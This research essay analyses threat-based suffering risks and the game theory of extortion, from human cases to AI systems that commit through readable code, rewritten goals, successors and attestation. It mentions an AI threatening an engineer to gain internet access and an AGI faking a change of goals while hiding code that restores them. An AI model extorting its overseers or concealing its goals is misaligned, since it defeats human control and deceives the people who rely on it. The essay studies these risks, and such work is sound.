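# Threat-based suffering risks and the commitment capabilities that extortion requires

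## What a threat-based suffering risk is and what has to be credible

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible event that would cause suffering on a scale far exceeding all that has existed on Earth so far. This is essentially the definition in *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) gives a slightly different one, suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance depends on how much suffering one should expect in the future anyway. Both definitions set a very high threshold. Meat producers killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020 (DiGiovanni, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*), but *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) excludes animal farming because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

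S-risks overlap with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An empty universe contains no suffering, so extinction alone is not an s-risk. An s-risk can also come true while humanity flourishes, as in a future Althaus and Gloor imagine, where some event adds 10^25 unhappy individuals to 10^35 happy ones. Populations of this size presuppose that civilisation spreads through space or creates minds inside computers, and philosophers still dispute whether a computer program could suffer. Settlers could cause an s-risk without AI by carrying wild animals to many other planets.

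Baumann's typology sorts s-risks by cause. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of something else an agent wants, and the agent either does not care or is unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. In an agential s-risk, somebody causes suffering on purpose, for example out of sadism, hatred of an outgroup or a wish for revenge. Threats are also agential, but unlike a sadist, someone who threatens to create suffering wants a concession from an opponent and would be content never to carry the threat out. DiGiovanni applies the point to AI systems in conflict, which might create something terrible as a tactic even though none of them values harm and every party ends up worse off.

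The suffering in a threat-based s-risk therefore occurs only if bargaining fails and the threatener carries out the threat.

One objection is that nobody would bother to make such threats. The forum post *ASI Already Knows About Torture* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that conventional threats take fewer resources and work better, and that most people, including the president of the United States, would not give in to save 10^50 simulated beings. This seems right about most present-day targets. It applies less to the case Althaus and Gloor had in mind, in which a compassionate faction faces one without compassion, because threats against distant or artificial minds can extract more from a target that cares more about them.

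### Where the worry came from

Althaus and Gloor credit the essayist Brian Tomasik, who wrote *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in the early 2010s, with essentially coining the term. Their 2016 article has one sentence on extortion. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld, then working at the center, proposed a defence in unpublished work that same year. He suggested giving an agent a surrogate goal, an added goal of no real value to its owner, so that threats would target it instead of what the owner cares about. The name "surrogate goal" dates from a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes threats, whether extortionate or part of an escalating conflict, as an important form of agential s-risk.

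By the end of 2019, conflict between advanced AI systems had become the Center on Long-Term Risk's main research topic. Its *Our plans for 2020* ranks strategic threats against altruistic values as possibly "among the largest sources of expected suffering". The document names both powerful AI agents and AI-assisted humans as possible threateners, and cites the Cold War as a precedent. The Center held three workshops in 2019 and circulated nine internal articles and working papers to participants, but acknowledged that it had published less than it intended. The main public document of the period is Clifton's (2020) research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

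The worry about threat-based suffering risks (s-risks) began with a small group of people reasoning about futures with no close precedent. Baumann's typology leaves open how likely each kind of s-risk is, and DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction.

### Extortion, retaliation, trade and the default

A threatener makes a threat to change the behaviour of another party, the target. Deterrence is the use of threats to stop a target from acting, while compellence is their use to make it act or yield. Extortion is a form of compellence in which the threatener demands something from the target and threatens to respond to refusal with a harm it would otherwise have no reason to cause.

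Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, he keeps $9,000 and Alice has $11,000. If he refuses and she presses it, he has nothing and she has $9,500. Both end up with more money if Bob pays than if Alice presses the button, so formally they are bargaining over a surplus, as a buyer and a seller would.

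Whether a proposal is extortion or trade depends on the "default", which is what would have happened without the proposal. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default. Alice's proposal leaves Bob worse off than the default whatever he does, because without it she would have had no reason to touch the button. Retaliation also harms both sides, but it responds to an uncooperative or harmful act by the other party. If Bob had his own button and pressed it only after Alice pressed hers, he would be retaliating. People tend to find retaliation more respectable than extortion. Baumann attributes this to their effects, since the prospect of retaliation can keep people cooperative, which benefits most of them, while extortion is bad for nearly everyone. Retaliatory threats can still lead to enormous harm, and Baumann finds them about as worrying as extortion.

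The default is hard to define. Baumann's candidate is what each party would have done if it had simply pursued its own interest, but this gives odd results. For example, some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would walk past by default, so by this definition the law extorts help from the egoist, though few people would call that extortion.

Philosophers have argued over the same difficulty since Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes Nozick's best-known case, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, because the slave stands to gain, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, because nobody should be beating or owning the slave. Nozick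 used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Critics objected to his account of the baselines and to letting a subjective preference decide between them. Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion has to be wrongful. On one view, a robber's "your money or your life" is coercive but a police officer's order to drop a gun or be shot is not, while on a rival view both are.

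Under the self-interested default, most threats of astronomical suffering clearly count as threats, since few agents would have any other reason to create it. A case parallel to the slave case is harder to classify. Suppose that an AI system intends to run vast simulations full of suffering minds because the results are useful to it, and offers to stop in exchange for concessions. This is a trade under the self-interested default but a threat under the moral one. A target that refuses extortion but is open to trade would need to know which it was facing, and an extortionist would have a strong incentive to pretend that it was going to run the simulations anyway.

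### Harm, threat and assurance

Clifton uses "credibility" to mean whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. If Bob refuses Alice's demand, pressing the button will cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so he may well conclude that she is bluffing. She can respond with a credible commitment, which means binding herself to a future action in a way that Bob has good reason to believe. A commitment device is anything that removes the option of going back on a commitment or attaches a penalty to doing so.

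Alice also needs Bob to believe that she won't press the button if he pays. If he expects her to press it anyway, he has no reason to pay the $1,000. The economist Thomas Schelling saw this in the 1960s, and *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, takes up his point that "one more step and I shoot" works only with the implied promise, or assurance, "And if you stop I won't." Extortion therefore has three requirements. The threatener must be able to do the harm, and the target must believe both that the harm will follow a refusal and that it will not follow compliance.

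Distinguishing these three requirements is useful because they may call for quite different technology. Nobody today can create suffering on the scale of an s-risk, so the ability to do the harm has to come from some future development. The other two requirements may not depend on future developments.

Assurance is easy to overlook, and many real threats seem to fail without it. Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a 2025 book on coercion between states, reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. These figures alone don't show that assurance was missing, since governments mostly make threats over things their opponents are reluctant to give up. Records from Iraq are stronger evidence. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein gave up his weapons programmes without fully disclosing them, and came to believe that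 the sanctions would continue however much he complied. He told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, so he defied the demands.

Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, since a powerful state can always make further demands. In their survey experiment, Americans judged an imaginary dispute with China. Greater Chinese power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, though a past record of restraint made the assurances more credible. An agent able to create astronomical suffering would face an extreme form of this problem, because the target would have to trust it to stop at one demand while it kept the means to make another.

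The assurance need not be perfect, though. Muammar Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 after long suspecting that the United States and Britain would disarm him and attack anyway. Eight years later, their air power helped topple him. In Pauly's reading, targets accept a larger risk of punishment after compliance when the punishment for defiance is more severe. If that holds for the worst threats imaginable, a fairly weak assurance might be enough to make targets comply.

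### Human-level and superhuman commitment

Human-level commitment covers the ways people and their institutions already bind themselves. A gang that has carried out earlier threats has a reputation to protect. Visible anger suggests that someone may strike back even when doing so hurts them. Courts enforce contracts, although Clifton notes that the law does not usually let a threatener ask to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. People can also delegate the decision to someone with firm orders or to a simple machine. The standard examples are the driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window and the doomsday device that goes off without further human choice.

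To commit to threats more credibly than people can, AI systems would need abilities that people lack. Two AI systems might inspect each other's source code to learn in advance how the other would respond to a refusal. A system might rewrite itself so that it can no longer back down, and prove to others that it has done so. Or it might build a successor agent that is bound to carry out the threat. Advanced AI systems won't necessarily have these abilities. Clifton points out that AI systems lack some of the signals evolution gave people, such as credible anger, and that they may be opaque to those they deal with.

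"Superhuman" in this sense means something different from "transformative". Clifton, following Holden Karnofsky (2016), defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That could be a single powerful agent, or people using an array of strong but narrow tools. In the second case, humans might have new means of doing harm but still commit themselves to threats in the old ways. Clifton says that catastrophic failures of cooperation could happen among people with such tools.

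One view is that extortion on this scale requires a superhuman ability to commit. Carrying out a huge threat after a refusal would use up resources and achieve nothing, and the usual ways humans make threats credible don't fit the situation well. A reputation takes repeated dealings to build, for example, while an s-risk threat might be made only once. Baumann adds that commitment is hard to demonstrate when the harm lies in the distant future, after the conflict is over. In one of his scenarios, an AI system demands that an engineer connect it to the internet and threatens to kill the engineer after it takes over the world if the engineer refuses. Baumann doubts that the AI could commit to this credibly, since after the takeover it would have no reason to bother with the engineer. On this view, people have been protected by their inability to bind themselves to such threats, and machines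 that can bind themselves would remove that protection.

The opposing view is that people have always been able to make threats credible enough for extortion. Kidnappers collect ransoms, even from several governments that had signed a G8 pledge not to pay them. The nuclear powers threatened each other for decades with destruction that would have made little sense to carry out. DiGiovanni's view that the known causes of war between rational human parties would also apply to AI systems lends this some support. When the threatened harm is immense, even a small chance that the threatener would carry out the threat may be enough to make a target comply. If this view is right, a new capacity to cause suffering could be dangerous well before anyone can verify source code.

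Better commitment abilities could also raise or lower the risk. A target that fully believes a threat will often give in, and an empty threat hurts nobody if the target ignores it. The suffering comes when the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat and the target either doubts this or has bound itself to refuse. Baumann finds no obvious solution even in the extreme case of two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The target might deter the threat by committing to refuse, or the threatener might commit first and get its way.

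Clifton's agenda suggests nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets as historical case studies. Clifton cautions that it is unclear how much we can learn from them about dealings between AI systems, but they may be particularly relevant where humans still make some of the decisions.

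## Game theory of threats between ordinary actors

On the simplest analysis, Alice's threat against Bob should fail. Suppose they meet only once, each cares only about their own money, and both know all the amounts involved. Alice first decides whether to threaten Bob. Bob then pays the $1,000 or refuses. If he refuses, Alice decides whether to press the button.

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last move. Once Bob has refused, pressing would only cost Alice $500, so she won't press. Bob can predict this, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she won't make the threat if doing so takes even a little trouble.

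In another pair of plans, Alice presses if Bob refuses, and Bob pays. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing plans alone. Bob would lose everything by refusing, and Alice doesn't have to carry out her threat as long as he pays. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. Alice's plan fails this test because, if Bob did refuse, she would do better not to press.

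*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) builds much of its theory of bargaining on this problem. A threatener with no incentive to carry out a threat may still have a strong incentive to commit to it. Schelling's example comes from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo has nothing to gain from torturing his prisoner, but the threat of torture becomes useful to him when the man's sister comes to plead for her brother's life. He threatens to torture the brother unless she gives in to his advances.

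### How credible a threat has to be

Alice's threat can work even if Bob is unsure that she will press. If he thinks she will press with probability p, refusing costs him p × $10,000 on average, while paying costs him $1,000 for certain. Paying is better once p exceeds 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. This threshold is the critical risk, and in general it equals the loss from giving in divided by the threatened loss.

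The idea comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who gave public lectures on coercion in Boston in 1959. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* illustrates it with a victim who loses 20 by complying and 100 if the threatener punishes a refusal, which gives a critical risk of 1/5. These numbers are utilities, not dollars. If losing everything would be more than ten times as bad for Bob as losing $1,000, his critical risk is below 0.1.

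One of Ellsberg's cases was a bank robbery in New York in December 1958. A grey-haired woman passed a teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid, that she had two men in the bank, and that she would throw the acid in his face unless he filled a bag with money. The teller could see only a colourless liquid in a water glass, but he handed over $3,420. He had little to lose by complying, since the money belonged to the bank, so even a modest chance that the liquid was acid was enough reason to do so.

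Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used the same term, critical risk, for the Soviet Union's decision whether to strike first. It was the probability of an American nuclear strike at which the Soviet Union would do equally well to strike first or wait. He worried that if this probability were low, even highly ambiguous signs of an attack could lead the Soviet Union to strike. Similarly, weak evidence that a threatener is serious may be enough to make a target of extortion with a very low critical risk give in.

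Alice has a threshold of her own. Suppose she binds herself completely, so that the button goes off if Bob refuses. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't. If q is the chance that he pays, the threat is worth making when q × 1,000 is greater than (1 − q) × 500, which means that q has to exceed 500/1,500, or 1/3. In general, the chance of a concession has to exceed the cost of execution divided by the sum of the gain and that cost. The two thresholds move differently as the terms of the threat change:

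| Version of the threat | Critical risk for Bob | Chance of payment a bound Alice needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original: demand $1,000, harm $10,000, cost to Alice $500 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Demand of only $10 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Demand of $9,000 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Button costs Alice $5,000 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Twice the harm at twice the cost | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* analyzes much of the same problem using ratios. He expects extortion to work well only if the threatener stands to gain more than it would lose by carrying out the threat, if the target would lose less than half as much by giving in as it would from execution, and if execution would hurt the target more than the threatener. The first two conditions mean that both thresholds in the table must be below one half. But a threat can succeed even when a threshold is above one half. A demand for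 $6,000 would have a critical risk of 0.6 and could still succeed against Bob if he were 70 percent sure that Alice would press.

Schelling also denied that a threat has to harm the target more than the threatener. The driver of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it. The relative harm matters mostly because a threat that is ruinous to carry out is harder to believe.

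### What happens as the harm grows

If Alice could destroy something Bob valued at $10 million, a one in 10,000 chance that she would do it would justify Bob paying her $1,000 not to. This is the main theoretical reason to think that catastrophic extortion might work without any superhuman ability to commit.

Low thresholds also help bluffers. Suppose that slightly more than one in ten owners of such a button really would press it, and that Bob can't tell them from the rest. Any owner can then threaten him, and he does better to pay whoever asks. With $10 million at stake, a couple of fanatics among 10,000 owners would be enough.

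This arithmetic assumes that Bob's estimate of p stays the same as the threatened harm grows, and it probably won't. Schelling thought that a threat could be too large only if its size made people disbelieve it, as they might if someone threatened atomic destruction over a small misdemeanour. The strength of a threat depends on p multiplied by the harm, so a tenfold increase in the harm weakens the threat if it makes execution seem less than a tenth as likely.

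Repeated demands raise the cost of giving in. Alice still has the button after Bob pays once, so she can demand more. If Bob expects five demands of $1,000 and would pay them all, his critical risk is 0.5. If he expects ten, he gains nothing by starting to pay. Other extortionists may also hear that he pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an extreme case, a "threat auction" in which several extortionists outbid one another by making larger and larger threats against the same target. The target cannot satisfy them all, so some might carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions would not work well, because they make a policy of never giving in more attractive.

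Bob also needs enough assurance that paying will prevent the harm. In the original example he can assume this, since pressing the button after he has paid would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. But if the harm would still follow payment with probability s, Bob should pay only if p exceeds s by more than the demand divided by the harm (slightly less in the original example, because the money he hands over can no longer be destroyed). For an immense harm the required gap is tiny, but p must still be greater than s.

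Finally, carrying out a larger threat usually means a larger loss for the threatener. The last row of the table shows the trade-off when that loss grows in proportion to the harm. Bob needs less convincing that Alice will follow through, but Alice has to be more confident that he will pay. Baumann concludes that threateners would not necessarily choose the largest threat they could make.

Even without exotic weapons, people can do far more harm than they usually threaten. Schelling hastily calculated that an ordinary high-school graduate of the time had to work fairly hard to produce $3,000 or $4,000 of value a year but could destroy a hundred times as much. He thought it fortunate that extortionists usually have to identify themselves and communicate openly.

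### How people make threats credible

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of one of the Boston lectures, described four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can become irrevocably bound to carry it out, put up something to be forfeited by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Actually being irrational also works, and Ellsberg's example was Hitler. Schelling developed similar ideas at about the same time, largely independently.

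A reputation is a kind of forfeit. Alice loses $500 by pressing, but she comes out ahead if ten other potential targets are watching and pressing raises each one's chance of paying her $1,000 by more than five percentage points. Schelling pointed out that this requires publicity, because the audience has to see both the original demand and how the dispute ended.

Reputation can also protect the target. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a forum post, considers a single target facing many possible extortionists, such as a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. The target has a strong reason to resist, because giving in would encourage the other extortionists. A threatener with no other victims gains nothing by following through. Baumann expects that carrying out threats harms the threatener's reputation more often than it helps, though he is far from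 sure.

Even an extortionist with a long list of victims can fail to make a credible threat. If everyone knows who the last victim will be, Alice will have no reputation left to protect, so she won't press the button if that victim refuses. The second-to-last victim can then reason the same way, and so on back to the first. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a little uncertainty can block this reasoning. If the victims think Alice might be someone who likes pressing the button, she has a reason to act like such a person until near the end.

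Anger can make people do things they would not do if they cared only about money. *Credible Threats*, a working draft by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), models how a threat could produce the anger needed to carry it out. In one version of their game, player 1 chooses between two ways to split $20 with player 2. She can share, which gives her $7 and him $13, or grab, which gives her $17 and him $3. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or punish her by cutting both payments to zero. If he cares only about money, he accepts.

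In the model, player 2 becomes frustrated when the most he can still get is less than he expected, and frustration makes him dislike every dollar that goes to player 1. The parameter θ measures how strongly frustration turns into aggression. If he expected her to share, her grabbing leaves him $10 short, and he punishes her if θ × 10 × 17 is greater than 3, which requires a θ of only about 0.02. If he expected her to grab, he feels no frustration and takes the $3. If he threatens to punish her and thinks she believes him, he comes to expect her to share, and is then angry enough to punish her if she doesn't.

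Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model on 294 participants, and in half of the sessions player 2 could send a message first. Messages raised the rate of sharing from 41 to 58 percent. In the basic version of the game, player 1 shared 66 percent of the time after a threat and 46 percent after any other message. When player 1 grabbed instead, player 2 punished 43 percent of the time after having made a threat and 18 percent after having sent any other message. Player 2 chose whether to threaten, so part of this difference may arise because people who already meant to punish were more likely to make threats.

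Most people who made these threats took the money instead of carrying them out. In the sessions with messages, player 1 put the chance of punishment at 60 percent on average, but player 2 planned to punish with a probability of only 45 percent, so some of the deterrence came from player 1 overestimating how likely player 2 was to punish. Punishment was also rarer when it cost more. In the basic game without messages, 65 percent punished when it cost them $1, but only 8 percent did when it cost $5. This kind of anger may not be enough to make someone carry out a threat that would use up a large share of their resources.

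Schelling proposed a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose Alice can't bring herself to make the harm certain if Bob refuses, but can connect the button to a device that triggers it with a probability of 11 percent. Bob's expected loss from refusing is $1,100, so he should pay. Alice's expected cost after a refusal falls from $500 to $55, and she now needs only about a 5 percent chance of payment to make the threat worthwhile. She can also use this method to back a small demand with a huge weapon. If the harm and the cost were both a thousand times larger, a chance of about one in 9,000 would have the same effect on Bob, and her expected cost would still be about $55.

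For this to work, Alice must give up control over whether the button is pressed. If she keeps the choice and says only that she might press it, Bob will expect her not to. In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, each side steps onto a slope where it may slip despite its best efforts and drag the other down with it. Governments can create such a risk without a randomising device because crises bring false alarms, panic and misunderstood orders. Fighting a limited war, for example, exposes both sides to a small probability of an enormous one. People can clearly make threats of this kind, but if they make enough of them, some of the disasters will happen.

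Delegation shifts the decision to carry out a threat to someone with different incentives, so it can be rational to choose an irrational agent. Schelling mentions extortionists who employ thugs and sadists to collect, and agents whose pay or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat while someone else bears the further costs. In one of his numerical examples, a player irrevocably gives the last move and a share of the payoffs to a third party who prefers to carry out the threat. The player ends up with 3 instead of 1, even after paying for the help.

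Irreversible moves leave the opponent with the last chance to avoid disaster. Schelling found an example in a comic strip in which an American pilot wants to stop Communist ships from capturing a Chinese Nationalist vessel. He has no authority to attack, and nobody would believe him if he threatened to. Instead, he has his planes drop burning fuel in a ring around the ships, so they must reverse their engines or sail into the flames.

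The opponent also has to know about the commitment, and announcing it is rarely enough. For example, someone can show an opponent a loaded gun in person but can't prove over the telephone that it is loaded. Baumann suggests that a threatener might demonstrate commitment by carrying out part of the threat. If the threat is to create suffering, even successful extortion might then cause some suffering.

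### Threats that take time to carry out

Torture takes time, unlike a threat carried out by pressing a button, so the torturer can reconsider throughout. *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) models an interrogator who wants information from a suspect who may have none. The interrogator prefers to avoid torture, whether for moral reasons, from fear of prosecution or because it ties up staff and cells. In each period, the suspect can either reveal some verifiable information or suffer torture.

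The interrogator has two commitment problems. An informed suspect would talk sooner if he knew the torture would continue until he talked, but the interrogator will stop once convinced that the suspect knows nothing. The suspect would also be more willing to talk if doing so would end the torture, but once he reveals something, the interrogator knows that he is worth torturing for more. Both problems encourage the suspect to stay silent.

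Each period of silence makes the interrogator less confident that the suspect is informed. Suppose that half of all suspects know something and that an informed suspect talks with a probability of one half in each period. The chance that a silent suspect is informed falls to a third after one period, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. Eventually it is too low to justify more torture. Baliga and Ely show that this limits the number of periods a suspect has to endure, and that the limit depends on neither the value of the information nor the length of a period. If the interrogator can reconsider every hour instead of every day, the same number of periods covers much less time, so the threat is weaker and extracts less. As the periods shrink toward zero, torture becomes worthless to the interrogator.

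Harsher methods can make a suspect less willing to start talking, because he has reason to expect that if he talks under threat of sleep deprivation, waterboarding will come next. Delegating to a specialist who likes torture also has drawbacks. The specialist will persist with a silent suspect, but won't stop when the suspect cooperates. The suspect also knows that because torture happens in secret, the employer can quietly dismiss the specialist as soon as he holds out.

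The model applies only partly to extortion. A threatener who knows that the target can meet the demand won't come to see the target as an innocent with nothing to give, but may still conclude after enough refusals that the target will never give in. The difficulty of stopping after a concession applies directly. Suffering on the scale of an s-risk would also presumably take a long time to create. A human extortionist would have to keep spending resources on it after the demand had been refused and there was nothing more to gain, and would have many occasions to stop. Ordinary commitment therefore looks weaker for such a threat than for one that a single irreversible act can carry out, unless the threatener can start a process that nobody can halt.

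### The paradox of deterrence

Philosophers have asked whether a rational agent can sincerely make a threat without any outside device to enforce it. In a 1978 article on the paradoxes of deterrence, Gregory Kavka described situations in which intending to retaliate seems right because it prevents an attack, although retaliating would be wrong. In his later "toxin puzzle", which isolates the problem of intention, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make them ill for a day. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so by then they have no reason to drink. People who know this in advance seem unable to form the intention, however much they want the money.

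MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes two views of rational intention from the philosopher David Gauthier. In 1984 Gauthier held that an intention is rational if forming it best serves the agent's aims, and that carrying it out is then rational too, even at a loss. On this view, Alice could rationally intend to press the button if the intention made Bob likely enough to pay, and would be rational to press it if he refused. By 1994 Gauthier accepted an intention as rational only if the agent could expect to be better off after acting on it than if they had never formed it. Alice's intention fails this test because pressing the button leaves her with $9,500, and she would have had $10,000 without the threat. Many promises to cooperate still pass, since keeping them can leave both parties better off.

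MacIntosh objects that the later theory prevents people who badly want to avert an attack from forming the intention that would most reduce the risk of one. He proposes that agents change what they care about. Alice would have to start wanting to press the button if Bob refused, and once she wanted this, pressing it would be rational in the ordinary sense. Many philosophers would call it bad faith to change one's aims for such a reason, but MacIntosh argues that this objection leads to contradictions.

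It is doubtful that people can change their aims at will, but anger can have a similar effect involuntarily. Some participants in an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues punished others at their own expense, and they didn't need a theory of rational intention to do it. The paradox matters most for a calm, consistent agent that acts alone and faces an opponent who can see its real intentions, and people who make threats are seldom in that position.

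### Why threateners carry out threats

If both parties knew everything and could reason perfectly, nobody would carry out a threat in the one-shot game. Either Alice could bind herself and Bob would pay, or she could not and Bob would ignore her. The political scientist James Fearon posed the same puzzle about war in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fighting is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. In the example, once Alice has bound herself, any payment of less than $10,000 leaves both of them better off than pressing the button does. Fearon's two main explanations for why bargaining fails anyway are private information that the parties have reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems. He thought a third explanation, that the thing in dispute cannot be divided, was less important.

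Private information matters because Alice usually can't tell how Bob will respond. Suppose that half the people in his position will pay and half will refuse whatever she does. If Alice is bound to carry out her threats when targets refuse, she makes $250 per threat on average and carries out half of them. She would still break even if two out of three targets refused. So a threatener can be rational and self-interested, dislike carrying out threats, and still carry out most of them.

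Talking does little to solve this. A Bob who would pay if pressed has reason to pose as someone who never gives in, and an Alice who is bluffing will say that she is bound to carry out her threat. Even honest statements are therefore hard to believe, and people can end up testing each other's resolve by refusing. A threat may also fail to reach its target. Schelling notes that a threatener who wrongly believes the message got through may have to carry out the threat, to the disadvantage of both.

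Fearon's commitment problems concern whether the parties will keep to a settlement. If a concession would make the threatener stronger, the target may prefer to resist while the threatener is still weak, even though both would gain from a deal they could trust. This problem arises when the threatener demands some of the target's weapons or territory, but not when it demands $1,000.

The target can also make commitments, using many of the same methods as the threatener. Schelling observes that threatening someone who has already committed to refusing can only make the mutual disaster certain. A target who seems obstinate, ignorant or disbelieving may discourage the threatener from making the threat. But if the threatener doesn't notice the target's commitment in time and becomes committed too, both lose.

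## What machine commitment would add, and races to commit first

AI systems could use most of the methods that people use to make threats credible. They might also have methods of their own, because software can be read, copied and tested in ways that people cannot.

### Programs that read each other

The simplest model of commitment through readable software is the program game, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses an action for its own player. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

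The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect. Tennenholtz's program, which later writers call CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to 1984, before Tennenholtz's paper.

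*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls such equilibria "extremely fragile". Two slightly different versions of CliqueBot will defect against each other. Less fragile programs respond to what the other program does rather than to its exact text. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Another type of program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and responds to the result. The small probability ensures that the chain of simulations within simulations eventually stops.

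Real agents will rarely see each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also model programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. Current language models can play program games, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85 percent on a test of reasoning about such programs.

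Most of this research concerns cooperation, but the same method supports extortion. Suppose Alice and Bob play a program game in which Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500. Her program presses the button unless Bob's program pays $1,000. Bob's program pays $1,000 if that will stop hers from pressing, and otherwise pays nothing. This is an equilibrium, because Bob would lose his $10,000 if he switched to a program that refuses, and if Alice switched to a larger demand, Bob's program would refuse it and she would lose $500 and receive nothing. The same pair of programs with $9,000 in place of $1,000 is also an equilibrium, but so is a pair in which Alice's program never presses the button and Bob's never pays.

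Readable code makes Alice's threat credible even in a single encounter, where it would otherwise fail, but it also makes Bob's refusal credible. The equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects of the other when choosing a program.

### Rewriting goals and building successors

MacIntosh proposes that a threatener should come to want to carry out the threat. This is hard for a person to do, but an AI system might do it by editing its goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities like a person's, that edits its goals to include a large penalty for breaking its word. Its threats and promises become credible because breaking them would be worse for it than keeping them. They expect an AGI to make such a change only if it expects the change to serve its existing goals,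 cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe.

The same ability could weaken older forms of commitment. An AGI that broke a promise could rewrite itself to win back trust, so it would have less to fear from a bad reputation, and others would be less confident that this fear would make it keep its promises. Others might also distrust an AGI that could bind itself to honesty but chose not to.

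An AGI would best serve its old goals by convincingly pretending to have changed them. It might even really change its goals, but first hide a program that later restores the old ones. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the altered AGI to spend resources searching itself for such a program.

An AI system could also commit itself without changing its own goals, by handing the decision to something simpler. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives the example of subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. With such abilities, an AI could make its commitments conditional on those of others, for instance by promising to cooperate only with parties that have made the same promise. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) adds that two AGIs could jointly build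 a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

Copying might help with private information, one of the main reasons threateners end up carrying out threats. Two AGIs could each make a copy, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report back only what the original agents need for a bargain. If this worked, Alice could learn whether Bob would give in before she committed to a threat. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* notes that earlier work on transparent programs had neglected private information. Among complex agents the method may take too much computation, since the only way to learn how willing another party is to fight may be to run demanding simulations of it.

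### Proving which code is running

A program game assumes that the code each player reads controls what the other player does. Clifton illustrates how this assumption can fail with two robots that play a Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program's output will control the other's hand. Similarly, Alice could show Bob a program that presses the button if he refuses, but keep a switch that disconnects the program.

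Part of the answer is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how such hardware can support remote attestation, in which it produces a cryptographic proof that an agent is running specific, unmodified code, and a distant party can check that proof.

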